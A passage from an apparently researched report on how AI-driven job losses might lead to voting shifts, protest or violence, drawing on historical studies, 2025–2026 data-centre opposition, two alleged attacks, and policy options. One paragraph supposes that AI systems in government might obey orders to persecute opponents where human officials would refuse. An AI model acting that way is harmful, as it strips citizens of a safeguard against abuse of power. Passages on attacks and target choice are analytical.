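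That comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers mostly grew on lighter soils because Britain's heavy clay was hard to work. Soil therefore influenced where farmers used machines, and it shouldn't have influenced riots in any other way. Parishes with more clay were similar to others in population, occupations and spending on poor relief, and they had seen no less unrest before 1830, but in 1830 they had fewer machines and fewer riots.

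By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure can't be right for the average machine, because the roughly 600 machines in the records would then have caused over 3,800 riots, more than took place. It makes sense only if there were several unrecorded machines for each recorded one. This is quite likely, because only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements that mentioned any. The study is much better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots each one caused.

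Other conditions mattered a great deal. Nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more remote half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed, and riots were more common near the village where the first one happened.

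Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread (7.6 against 5.5 percent), so mass unemployment doesn't seem to have been necessary for the riots. They followed a large loss of income, in one season, among people who mostly did the same work. Horses, women and boys ran the new machines, which created few skilled jobs for the men they replaced. Caprettini and Voth point out that more recent technologies have usually spread gradually and raised demand for skilled workers. AI could easily fit the older pattern better if it took over a large occupation within a few years.

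The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the riots may have helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have linked the Act to the fear of further unrest.

### Budget cuts and protest

People can blame a government for budget cuts more easily than they can blame anyone for losses caused by a machine. *Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, compares changes in public spending with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It counts the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported. In years when spending rose, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events. After cuts of more than 3 percent of national income, the average was 2.7, and after cuts of at least 5 percent, it was about 4. Tax rises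 made almost no difference.

A recession can cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that a government seemed to have copied from its neighbours. In this analysis, a cut of 2.5 percent of national income led to 1.7 more unrest events per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the ordinary calculation. The method assumes that neighbours' past budgets affect unrest only by influencing a country's own budget. To make this more plausible, they left out neighbours that had unrest themselves and adjusted for regional growth. As with the threshing machines, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

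Most of the extra events were demonstrations, riots and strikes, not coups or assassinations. The effect was stronger in countries with more telephones per person, as one would expect if people join in when they hear that others have.

This matters for AI because displacement could shrink tax revenue, as in Hammond's scenario, just as more people need help. A finance minister who then cuts unemployment benefits to balance the budget would add a grievance that people could blame on a specific person. Voth drew a similar lesson from the Swing riots, saying in an American Economic Association summary of that research that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. But the threshing study lacked the data to test whether more generous poor relief would have prevented riots, and the research on budget cuts supports his view more directly.

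Protests can start before people feel an economic loss. French protests in 1995 surged as soon as the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented his austerity plan to parliament, before most people could have felt its effects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can make it fail. He also criticises scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe and nobody fights back. The European data only partly support him. People reacted to announced plans, but Ponticelli and Voth found no sign that they protested ahead of a bad year for the whole economy. An employer that announces 10,000 job cuts would probably provoke more protest than a chief executive who predicts that millions of unspecified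 jobs will go.

### Losses that changed votes

Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than American employers lay off in a typical month, according to the Hindustan Times leading article. The losses affected elections but did not set off anything like the Swing riots.

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared American districts whose industries faced more or less competition from China. China's share of world manufacturing exports had risen from 4.8 to 15.1 percent in the decade after 2000. The study used only the import growth that came from China's increased capacity to export, excluding changes in what Americans wanted to buy. By 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House had risen by 13 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in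 one at the 25th. Moderate Democrats lost the most. In counties where most residents were not white, liberal Democrats gained instead, again mostly from moderates.

In presidential elections, the same difference in exposure added about one percentage point to the Republican candidate's vote share, which is small but enough to decide a close state. This result and the one for conservative Republicans are both statistically significant at the 10 percent level, but not at the usual 5 percent level. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

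There are two possible explanations for why people who lost income turned to a party that favours less redistribution. The first is that voters compete for shrinking public funds and back whoever seems to favour their own group. The second, from a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, is that an economic shock can change which group people feel they belong to. Someone who used to see politics as workers against owners may start to see it as the nation against foreigners and cosmopolitans, and then want tariffs more than benefits. Politicians can encourage that change when it wins them votes. Economic loss creates a grievance, but parties and the press have a lot of influence over whom people blame.

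Robots seem to have had a similar effect in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 (*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, 2021). A person's present job is a poor measure of exposure because automation may already have pushed them out of an earlier one. The researchers instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation.

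Piero Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspects the decline of trade unions helps explain why the reaction moved to the right. A union gives displaced workers a way to organise and an explanation of who is responsible, and when the union has gone, someone else can provide that explanation. Stanig and his co-authors were still collecting data to test this hypothesis.

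### Would graduates react differently?

The robots in those studies replaced factory workers, whereas AI threatens the jobs of many graduates. The Hindustan Times article argues that these workers have more political and social influence, so even a few lay-offs could provoke a backlash, and severe disruption could lead to "widespread unrest, even revolution". The same risk follows from Turchin's theory. A law graduate who can't find work as a lawyer knows how to write, argue and organise, and so do many of her friends. She may also have studied for years and gone into debt, which widens the gap between what she expected and what she can get. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor have argued that the Arab Spring of 2011 followed this pattern, because schooling in the region had expanded much faster than the supply of suitable jobs.

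But the Arab graduates lived under governments they could not vote out. Educated people in a democracy can use their influence quite effectively in ordinary politics. They vote more often than others, know officials and journalists, and can afford lawyers. They also usually have savings or a family home at risk, and Collier and Hoeffler's results suggest that people with more to lose are less willing to fight. The influence of white-collar workers makes a political reaction to AI more likely than the reaction to Chinese imports was, and probably makes it come sooner, but it doesn't obviously make violence more likely.

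Workers may also fail to unite. Balcazar argues in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that AI undermines some jobs while supporting others. His example is a factory where an assembler earns about 70 percent of a machine specialist's wage. Automation threatens the assembler, who has good reason to strike, but it makes the specialist more productive, so she gives up more by stopping work. She may also lose if the strike succeeds, because companies often pay for higher wages at the bottom by holding down wages further up. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, were not divided this way because machines devalued the skills of a whole trade at once. Balcazar expects AI's gains to go to top earners and a divided workforce to find it harder to win redistribution.

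His argument depends on AI continuing to create enough winners. He thinks it will, partly because of a mathematical proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running (the halting problem). The proof is correct but has little to do with jobs, because people can't solve the halting problem either and office work doesn't require it. In the task model described earlier, automation raises wages at first and lowers them once machines can do most tasks. A programmer who gains from AI in 2026 could be in the assembler's position a few years later, and the two would then have a common cause.

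Division among workers is more likely to prevent a general strike than to prevent all unrest. The Swing rioters, for example, were a small part of the population. Displaced workers who can't persuade their better-paid colleagues to strike have less bargaining power, and some may turn to more disruptive methods because the peaceful one has failed.

### Can democracies respond in time?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic about politics, arguing in his Windows on Theory essay that a permanent underclass can't last as long as a country remains democratic. Few American politicians in either party are committed to leaving everything to the market, and dislike of AI, unusually, unites voters on both sides. If AI hurts most voters economically, he writes, the government will have to respond. He adds that the policies will be much better if governments prepare them in advance than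 if they come out of a backlash.

The word "most" matters here because a majority can vote for its own protection, but AI might badly hurt 10 percent of workers while everyone else enjoys cheaper services. The China shock affected a minority concentrated in certain places. Elections put pressure on governments to react, but they don't ensure that the reaction helps. The American government eventually responded to the China shock with its highest tariffs since the 1930s, but these came long after the job losses and did little for the people who had suffered them.

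Money alone might not be enough to prevent revolt either. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, and the rest mainly for its purpose, company or status. A fifth said they would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income 20 percent above their salary. People who valued work mainly for its pay were the most in favour of dismantling existing political institutions. But among those who valued it for other reasons, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their industry. This may help explain why welfare payments have often failed to stop displaced workers from turning to populist parties. The survey can't show which belief came first, and people's answers about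 hypothetical payments may differ from what they would do if they received them.

Barak's prediction also depends on democracy surviving, which he doesn't take for granted. Governments rely on many officials, some of whom will leak documents or resign if told to persecute the opposition. AI systems doing the same work might comply. If they did, people would lose peaceful ways of changing their government, which would give them more reason to revolt. A revolt would also be less likely to succeed, because one of the main reasons revolutions succeed is that soldiers and officials stop obeying orders.

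### Votes, protest or revolt

People are most likely to respond to economic losses by voting when the losses build up over several elections and a party sees an advantage in taking up their cause. Americans responded to Chinese competition this way, but slowly. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and conservative Republicans' gains in the districts exposed to that competition appear clearly only from 2010. A three-year wave of automation could begin and end between two presidential elections, so people would lose their jobs before they could vote on a response.

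Protest therefore seems more likely in a fast transition than it was in earlier ones, especially in response to a particular decision that someone could still reverse, such as a mass lay-off or a cut in benefits. A gradual decline in hiring involves no such decision. Protest is also partly a sign that people expect the government to listen. Ponticelli and Voth found that budget cuts led to unrest only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies repress it. This result is less certain than their others because an earlier draft of *Austerity and Anarchy* reported broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies.

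For job losses to lead to revolt, the state also has to be short of money or divided, and many people have to think that nothing else will make it give way. AI has not brought any rich democracy close to this point. A poorer country that depends on call centres and outsourced programming could be more vulnerable. If AI replaced that work, the country would lose jobs, exports and tax revenue together, while the profits went to AI companies abroad that it has little power to tax.

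People can also move from voting to protest. In *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier working paper, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to robots made Europeans less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. They still expressed this by voting. If several elections in a row change nothing, some of them may stop believing that voting is worthwhile, and many more would then be ready to join a protest if the police handled it badly.

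## Protest and violence over AI since 2025

Most opposition to AI since 2025 has gone through ordinary politics. People have packed zoning meetings, voted out councillors and taken AI companies to court. There have also been strikes and street protests, which count as mild unrest, and a few threats and attacks, apparently by individuals. Very little of this opposition is clearly about jobs already lost to AI.

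### Local opposition to data centres

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are the main target of organised opposition in the United States. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) reports that it blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Both sources' figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local campaigns.

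The number of projects nearly quadrupled between those two quarters, but their total value rose by only a third. The average value per project therefore fell from about $4.9 billion to $1.7 billion, which suggests that opposition has spread from a few giant projects to many smaller ones.

The counts of blocked and delayed projects probably make the campaigns look more successful than they are, because a delayed project can still go ahead. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* reports that 1,416 American data centres were built or approved in 2025. If the two counts are comparable, that is about 19 for every project that residents blocked or delayed that year.

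People protest mostly for local reasons, most often electricity bills. The independent watchdog for the mid-Atlantic power grid attributed $9.3 billion of price increases in one year, 70 percent of the total, to demand from data centres. Tran estimates this at $300 to $400 per household, assuming that businesses pay none of it, but some analysts blame part of the increase on the grid operator's poor forecasts. Water is a problem in some places. Residents of Newton County, Georgia, reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began on a nearby Meta data centre. Secrecy also makes people angry. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for over a year before the public found out.

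Brookings argues that data centres have become a proxy for wider worries about AI, including job losses. This is plausible, since residents can object to a building at a public meeting, and no such meeting is held before an employer automates a job. But many of the same residents would probably oppose a chemical plant that raised their bills or used up their water, so not everyone who opposes a data centre should be counted as an opponent of automation.

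The campaigns have had results. By April 2026, towns and counties in at least 14 states had paused data-centre construction, and legislators in at least six states had proposed statewide pauses. Seven large AI and cloud companies signed a non-binding agreement with the White House to pay for the power plants and transmission lines their data centres need. Microsoft also promised to stop accepting local tax breaks.

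Opponents have won elections too. According to Tran, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed their entire town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data centre. In 2025, Democrats who campaigned mainly on electricity costs won two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points.

Candidates from both parties took up the issue early in the campaign for the November 2026 elections. In Michigan, Tom Leonard, a Republican running for governor, called for a one-year pause on construction. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, wanted developers to accept conditions on water, energy costs and community involvement. The industry also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a fund that supports pro-AI candidates, began with $140 million, according to Brookings, while a group organised by employees of AI companies collected small donations to campaign for more oversight.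 Voters care about electricity prices whatever causes them, so a victory for a candidate like Leonard would be stronger evidence of anger about bills than about AI.

Similar disputes have started abroad. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that Malaysia had its first protest at a data-centre construction site in February 2026, over environmental and health concerns. Opponents of data centres in the Spanish region of Aragon have challenged projects in court. People there seem angrier with their elected officials than with the American companies that own the buildings.

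### Labour protest

Workers' protests over AI have been smaller and have mostly come from people who were already organised. Video-game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA struck for nearly eleven months, until June 2025, over how companies could use AI to copy their voices and movements. Unlike young people who can't get a first job, they had a union, a contract to renegotiate and only a few employers to bargain with.

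Artists, journalists and writers have sued AI companies for using their work without permission, as Jacobin notes. These lawsuits are partly about income, but they also give people a peaceful way to seek compensation from a particular company. Other workers have no comparable claim. A bookkeeper, for example, usually can't sue anyone when their employer buys accounting software.

### Two attacks in April 2026

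In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson said the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. He and his eight-year-old son were unharmed.

The previous week, Gibson had backed a plan by the developer Metrobloks to build a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that residents had protested for months, partly because of past industrial pollution in the area. The company promised jobs and tax revenue and proposed a plan for managing the soil. Gibson continued to support the project after the shooting. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026)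 reports that opposition to data centres had been widespread in the county but had never before turned violent.

Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Investigators had made no arrests by 7 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). With no suspect known, the only direct evidence of a motive was the note, and its three words are about data centres rather than jobs.

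Four days after the shooting, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. In the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company.

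Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20.

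The state case had not reached trial by July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Moreno-Gama's lawyer said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment, but his lawyer was not asking for it at that stage.

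There is only thin evidence that he had an accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, relays a report that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout, but a friend or relative could have made the same call.

There have been many more threats than attacks. The Soufan Center, which monitors extremism, studied anti-AI posts using manual reading and automated collection. The most common threat was to sabotage a data centre, and some of the most menacing posts were about local decisions on whether to build one. The Center describes the number of violent comments as small but growing. Its May briefing gives no totals, so it is hard to judge how fast the number is growing or how much of the growth comes from people posting more about AI overall.

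### Fear of extinction, local anger and lost income

The apparent motives for the two April attacks have little in common, so the attacks may not be early signs of a revolt against AI. Neither is good evidence that inequality leads to violence. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama's writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He was a community college student with a part-time job at a pizzeria, and the public allegations don't include a claim that he had lost work to AI. The shooting at Gibson's home appears to have been about a single building.

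A solution to one grievance may do nothing for another. Higher unemployment benefits won't reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or stop a data centre from using a town's water. If governments treated all three grievances as economic, they could spend a lot on displaced workers and still see attacks of the kind alleged in April.

Mental illness makes motives even harder to establish. Psychosis and a political belief can contribute to the same act, and a court may never have to decide how much each mattered. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, according to The Soufan Center, but the group and many similar organisations distanced themselves from the attack. His lawyer said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures.

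Polls show widespread dislike of AI, particularly among young people. In an NBC poll from March 2026, negative views of AI exceeded positive views by 44 points among 18- to 34-year-olds, while positive views were slightly more common among men over 50. This fits the idea that people dislike AI more when it threatens their jobs, but young people also differ from older men in how they use technology and whom they trust. Disliking AI also does not mean being willing to riot over it. Tran cites polling in which nearly 80 percent of Trump voters said that AI needs more regulation, which is a demand for action through ordinary politics.

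Public sympathy for violence would be a more worrying sign. After the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killer's actions at least somewhat acceptable. The Soufan Center found similar messages of support after the attack on Altman's home, but far fewer. It is easy to approve of an attack in a poll or an online post, so these responses don't show how many people would take part in one.

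### Veilleux-Lepage's theory of AI and violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher whose work The Soufan Center discusses, has tried to explain how such different grievances could lead to violence. He argues that researchers have focused too much on how terrorists might use AI and too little on how AI changes the conditions that produce terrorists.

He sorts the grievances into three domains. The economic domain includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and data centres' use of electricity and water. The second concerns the power of states and institutions, including weak regulation, AI surveillance and the use of AI to choose targets in war. He also puts fear of extinction here, because people who fear it may conclude that governments won't restrain AI companies in time. The social and personal domain includes loneliness, the loss of a professional identity, and direct injuries,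 such as a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot.

The shooting at Gibson's home would belong to the economic domain, and the attack on Altman's home to the domain of institutions. But the economic domain covers both a resident who is worried about her well and a translator with no clients, so an attack in this domain may have nothing to do with lost income.

The accountability gap connects the three domains. AI can harm someone without any identifiable person having decided to harm them, so the victim may have a serious grievance but nobody obvious to blame. For example, if a program rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits, the official who sends the letter didn't make the decision, the engineers who built the program have never heard of him, and the minister who bought it approved the system but not his individual rejection.

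That would normally make collective action less likely, but Veilleux-Lepage expects the anger to move to other targets. People may direct it at whoever or whatever seems to represent the system, such as a well-known chief executive or a nearby data centre. When the most prominent targets hire guards, attackers may choose less protected ones, such as researchers at an open campus, an electrical substation or a local councillor whose home address is public. He adds that slow courts, regulators and welfare agencies make all of this worse.

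The April attacks are weaker evidence for the accountability gap than they might seem. Gibson had publicly backed the project that the note appears to refer to, so anyone angry about it had an identifiable politician to blame. Altman runs OpenAI and makes many of its important decisions. In both cases the attacker seems to have chosen someone responsible, not a substitute for a decision-maker who couldn't be found. The shooting also came before the attack on Altman's home, so that attack can't have led the shooter to choose an easier target, although executives had already been increasing their security.

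A better example of misplaced blame is the wave of attacks on mobile phone masts in 2020, when people destroyed about 90 in Britain alone. Many of the attackers believed a false story that 5G signals were connected to Covid-19. Veilleux-Lepage argues from this case that perceived harm can be enough to cause attacks on infrastructure, and adds that AI's critics can point to some real harms.

Veilleux-Lepage also discusses an April 2026 fire at a warehouse in Ontario, California, which caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a worker started it while filming himself complaining about his wages. Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to violence over economic loss, but the worker didn't mention AI. Veilleux-Lepage treats the fire as a model for what someone displaced by automation might do. That is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't show that AI was involved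 in the fire.

His framework is theoretical, and he says he hasn't tested it on a representative set of cases. He drew it from historical comparisons and a few recent incidents, mostly in North America and western Europe. One objection is that hundreds of millions of people have some of the grievances he describes, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any attacker will turn out to have had some grievance.

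Researchers could test parts of this framework. If the accountability gap matters, places where software decides benefit claims without a named official should see more threats against offices and staff than similar places where an official signs each decision. If attackers switch to easier targets, threats against local politicians should rise after AI companies increase their security, and by more than threats against politicians in general. Until someone collects this data, the framework is more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting how much violence there will be.

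### The dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

US intelligence documents have begun to warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres. Jacobin objects that this category groups together people worried about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power, and treats them all as an obstacle to progress. It sees the label as a quick way to silence critics and free large technology companies from democratic control.

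The objection is strongest where the people involved have done nothing illegal. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 states opposed data centres, according to The Soufan Center, while reports of violence remained very rare. If police started treating these groups as potential terrorists, they would mostly be watching people who go to planning meetings. That might discourage some of them from using the peaceful methods that have worked so far.

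But officials can't ignore the threats either. Gibson's son could have died, and few people will want to serve on a council if a vote on zoning puts their family at risk. Police have good reason to investigate someone who threatens to shoot a councillor, whatever the threat is about.

Veilleux-Lepage largely agrees with the critics. He calls opposition to displacement and to data centres legitimate, and he warns that treating it as extremism would probably make violence more likely, because people who already suspect that nobody will listen would take police surveillance as confirmation. He bases this partly on protests against nuclear power. Governments that made concessions early tended to avoid the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed protesters faced more radical opposition.

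One of his recommendations is in tension with that warning. He wants security agencies to monitor grievances, including the language people use about displacement, accountability and loss of status, because attackers may not belong to any known extremist movement. A trade union leaflet about automation could contain all three. Such monitoring would collect a great deal of lawful speech and very few plans for violence, and people who discovered they had been monitored would have a new grievance. Agencies could instead look only for threats, attempts to find officials' home addresses and preparations for an attack. They would miss some attackers who give no warning, but they would not have to decide which opinions about AI are extreme.

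## Policies to cushion displacement and prevent unrest

People are less likely to revolt over automation if they lose less income, get help soon after losing it and have a peaceful way to object. Governments can slow automation, support the people it displaces, spread ownership of the machines more widely, or give workers and towns more say over how AI is introduced. Some of these measures can start within weeks, but others would take many years to pay out much, and a programme that needs five years to set up would come too late for a three-year shock.

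### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the full text, which makes three points. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. They say it could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include much higher living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

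Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). People with such different politics could agree on it partly because it recommends no particular policy and uses "may" and "could" rather than making a forecast. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey from the month before, in which half of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Daron Acemoglu, long sceptical of claims about AI and productivity, signed the statement. He thinks AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026).

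Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argues in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is a good argument for insurance that pays out only when people lose income, because it would cost little if the shock never came. It is a weaker argument for slowing AI down, which has downsides whether or not mass displacement is coming.

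### Phasing automation in

Jamie Dimon, the CEO of JPMorgan, wants to slow some of the AI roll-out. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he used America's two million commercial truck drivers as an example, according to Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to 'save society'*. If driverless trucks replaced them all at once, he said, people earning $150,000 a year might get $25,000 in their next job, and there would be civil unrest. He wants governments to give companies incentives to phase in such changes, and to help displaced workers with income support, relocation, early retirement and retraining. Most truck drivers earn much less than $150,000, but a drop to $25,000 would be severe even from half that salary.

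Phasing in automation helps partly because people leave their jobs anyway. Suppose 5 percent of drivers retire or change career each year and nobody replaces them. The workforce would be 14 percent smaller after three years and 40 percent smaller after ten, without any dismissals. A ten-year phase-in would still leave many drivers to compensate, but far fewer than an overnight change.

The delay costs companies money, because they keep paying people for work that a machine could do more cheaply, and they pass some of this cost on to customers. No company wants to do this alone. Dimon himself said that a firm that ignores AI will lose to its competitors, and he expects JPMorgan to have fewer employees in five years. A phase-in therefore needs a rule or subsidy that covers a whole industry. This is feasible for trucks, which need permission to use public roads, but much harder for office work,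 where a regulator can't easily see whether software has replaced an accountant.

China's government has instead urged companies to adopt AI without laying off workers, according to the Hindustan Times leading article. This protects people who already have jobs at their employers' expense, and a government with enough influence over companies can start immediately. But a company that can't dismiss anyone can still stop hiring. Most of the displacement visible in American payroll data has happened this way, so a ban on lay-offs would have done little for the young workers affected. It could even hurt them, since employers are more cautious about hiring people they can't later dismiss. Companies that have to pay for both workers and machines would also have higher costs than rivals that start out with few staff.

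Severance pay is a milder limit, because it makes dismissal more expensive without forbidding it. Workers receive it as soon as they lose their jobs, unless the employer has gone bankrupt. Only about a quarter of American workers have a severance plan, according to IZA World of Labor.

The Hindustan Times article opposes slowing technology at all. It argues that AI will probably bring enormous benefits, including progress against disease and poverty, and that the world would be far worse off if the Luddites had stopped the automation of textile mills. This is a strong argument against stopping AI altogether, but whether a delay of a few years is worthwhile depends on how much money automation saves. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and could get only $30,000 elsewhere. If a machine does the job for $45,000, automation saves the employer $5,000 a year and costs the worker $20,000, so delay does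 more good than harm. If the machine costs $5,000, the employer saves $45,000. It is then better to automate the job and compensate the worker in full, which still leaves $25,000 a year.

But officials usually won't know which case applies, and every company has a reason to say its savings are large. Delay makes the most sense where many people in one occupation would lose their jobs at once and the savings are modest. Otherwise, compensation is usually better, provided governments actually pay it.

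### Insurance against lost pay

Unemployment insurance is the quickest form of compensation to expand because the offices and payment systems already exist. American employers fund it through payroll taxes, and it normally pays part of a worker's former wage for up to 26 weeks. It does nothing for graduates who have never had a job and little for most freelancers. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming Unemployment Insurance for the Twenty First Century Workforce* (2023) proposes national minimum standards, funded by gradually raising to $45,000 the amount of each salary subject to the federal unemployment tax. It would also let self-employed people pay up to $200 a year into their own accounts, with matching contributions.

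Displaced workers lose more income to lower pay in their next job than to unemployment, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* Wage insurance covers part of the drop in pay. An American programme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would get $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

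Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested the programme by comparing workers who were slightly older than 50 when they lost their jobs with those who were slightly younger. Their sample covered 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. In *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), they report that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Eligible workers earned more than $18,000 extra over four years, not counting the subsidy, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The government got its money back through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment payments.

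These are unusually good results, but they come from a small programme in an economy where jobs were still available. If most applicants had wage insurance, employers might offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up some of the difference. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who can't find work, so it is much better suited to a transition in which AI lowers pay than to one in which AI eliminates jobs.

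### Does retraining work?

Wage insurance was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Under the programme's later rules, groups of workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor and show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. If the department agreed, taxpayers funded up to about two years of training, and weekly payments. When an interviewer in Davos told Dimon that the programme had worked very badly, he agreed and said governments need something that works this time.

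The most widely cited evaluation, by Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, is discouraging. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) compared participants, most of whom lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with ineligible unemployed people matched on age, education, past earnings, local area and many other characteristics. About two thirds of participants received some education or training, against 27 percent of the comparison group. But in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either about the same or $3,300 less, depending on the comparison group used. Only 37 percent of the employed trainees worked in the occupation they had trained for. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports an estimated net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

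In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Muhlhausen (2013) cited the evaluation as further evidence that the programme was ineffective and costly. D'Amico and Schochet were more cautious, noting that about half of the trainees finished their courses after the 2007–2009 recession had begun, while the comparison group had more chance to find work before it. A four-year follow-up may also be too short to judge two-year courses.

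Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* uses the fact that some government investigators approved many more petitions than others, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Using records for 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those whose petitions succeeded earned $50,000 more over ten years, although trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in income while studying. By the end of the decade, they no longer earned more per year. Hidden differences between workers are less likely to skew this comparison than one based on matching, so Hyman's result is probably closer to the truth for people whose cases could have gone either way.

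We can't tell from either study whether retraining would work in a fast AI transition. A machinist laid off in 2005 could train as a nurse and expect hospitals to need nurses when she finished, but a bookkeeper who starts a two-year course in 2027 has much more reason to worry that AI will be able to do her new job by the time she finishes. Short courses with an employer who has already promised a job seem safer, though they reach fewer people.

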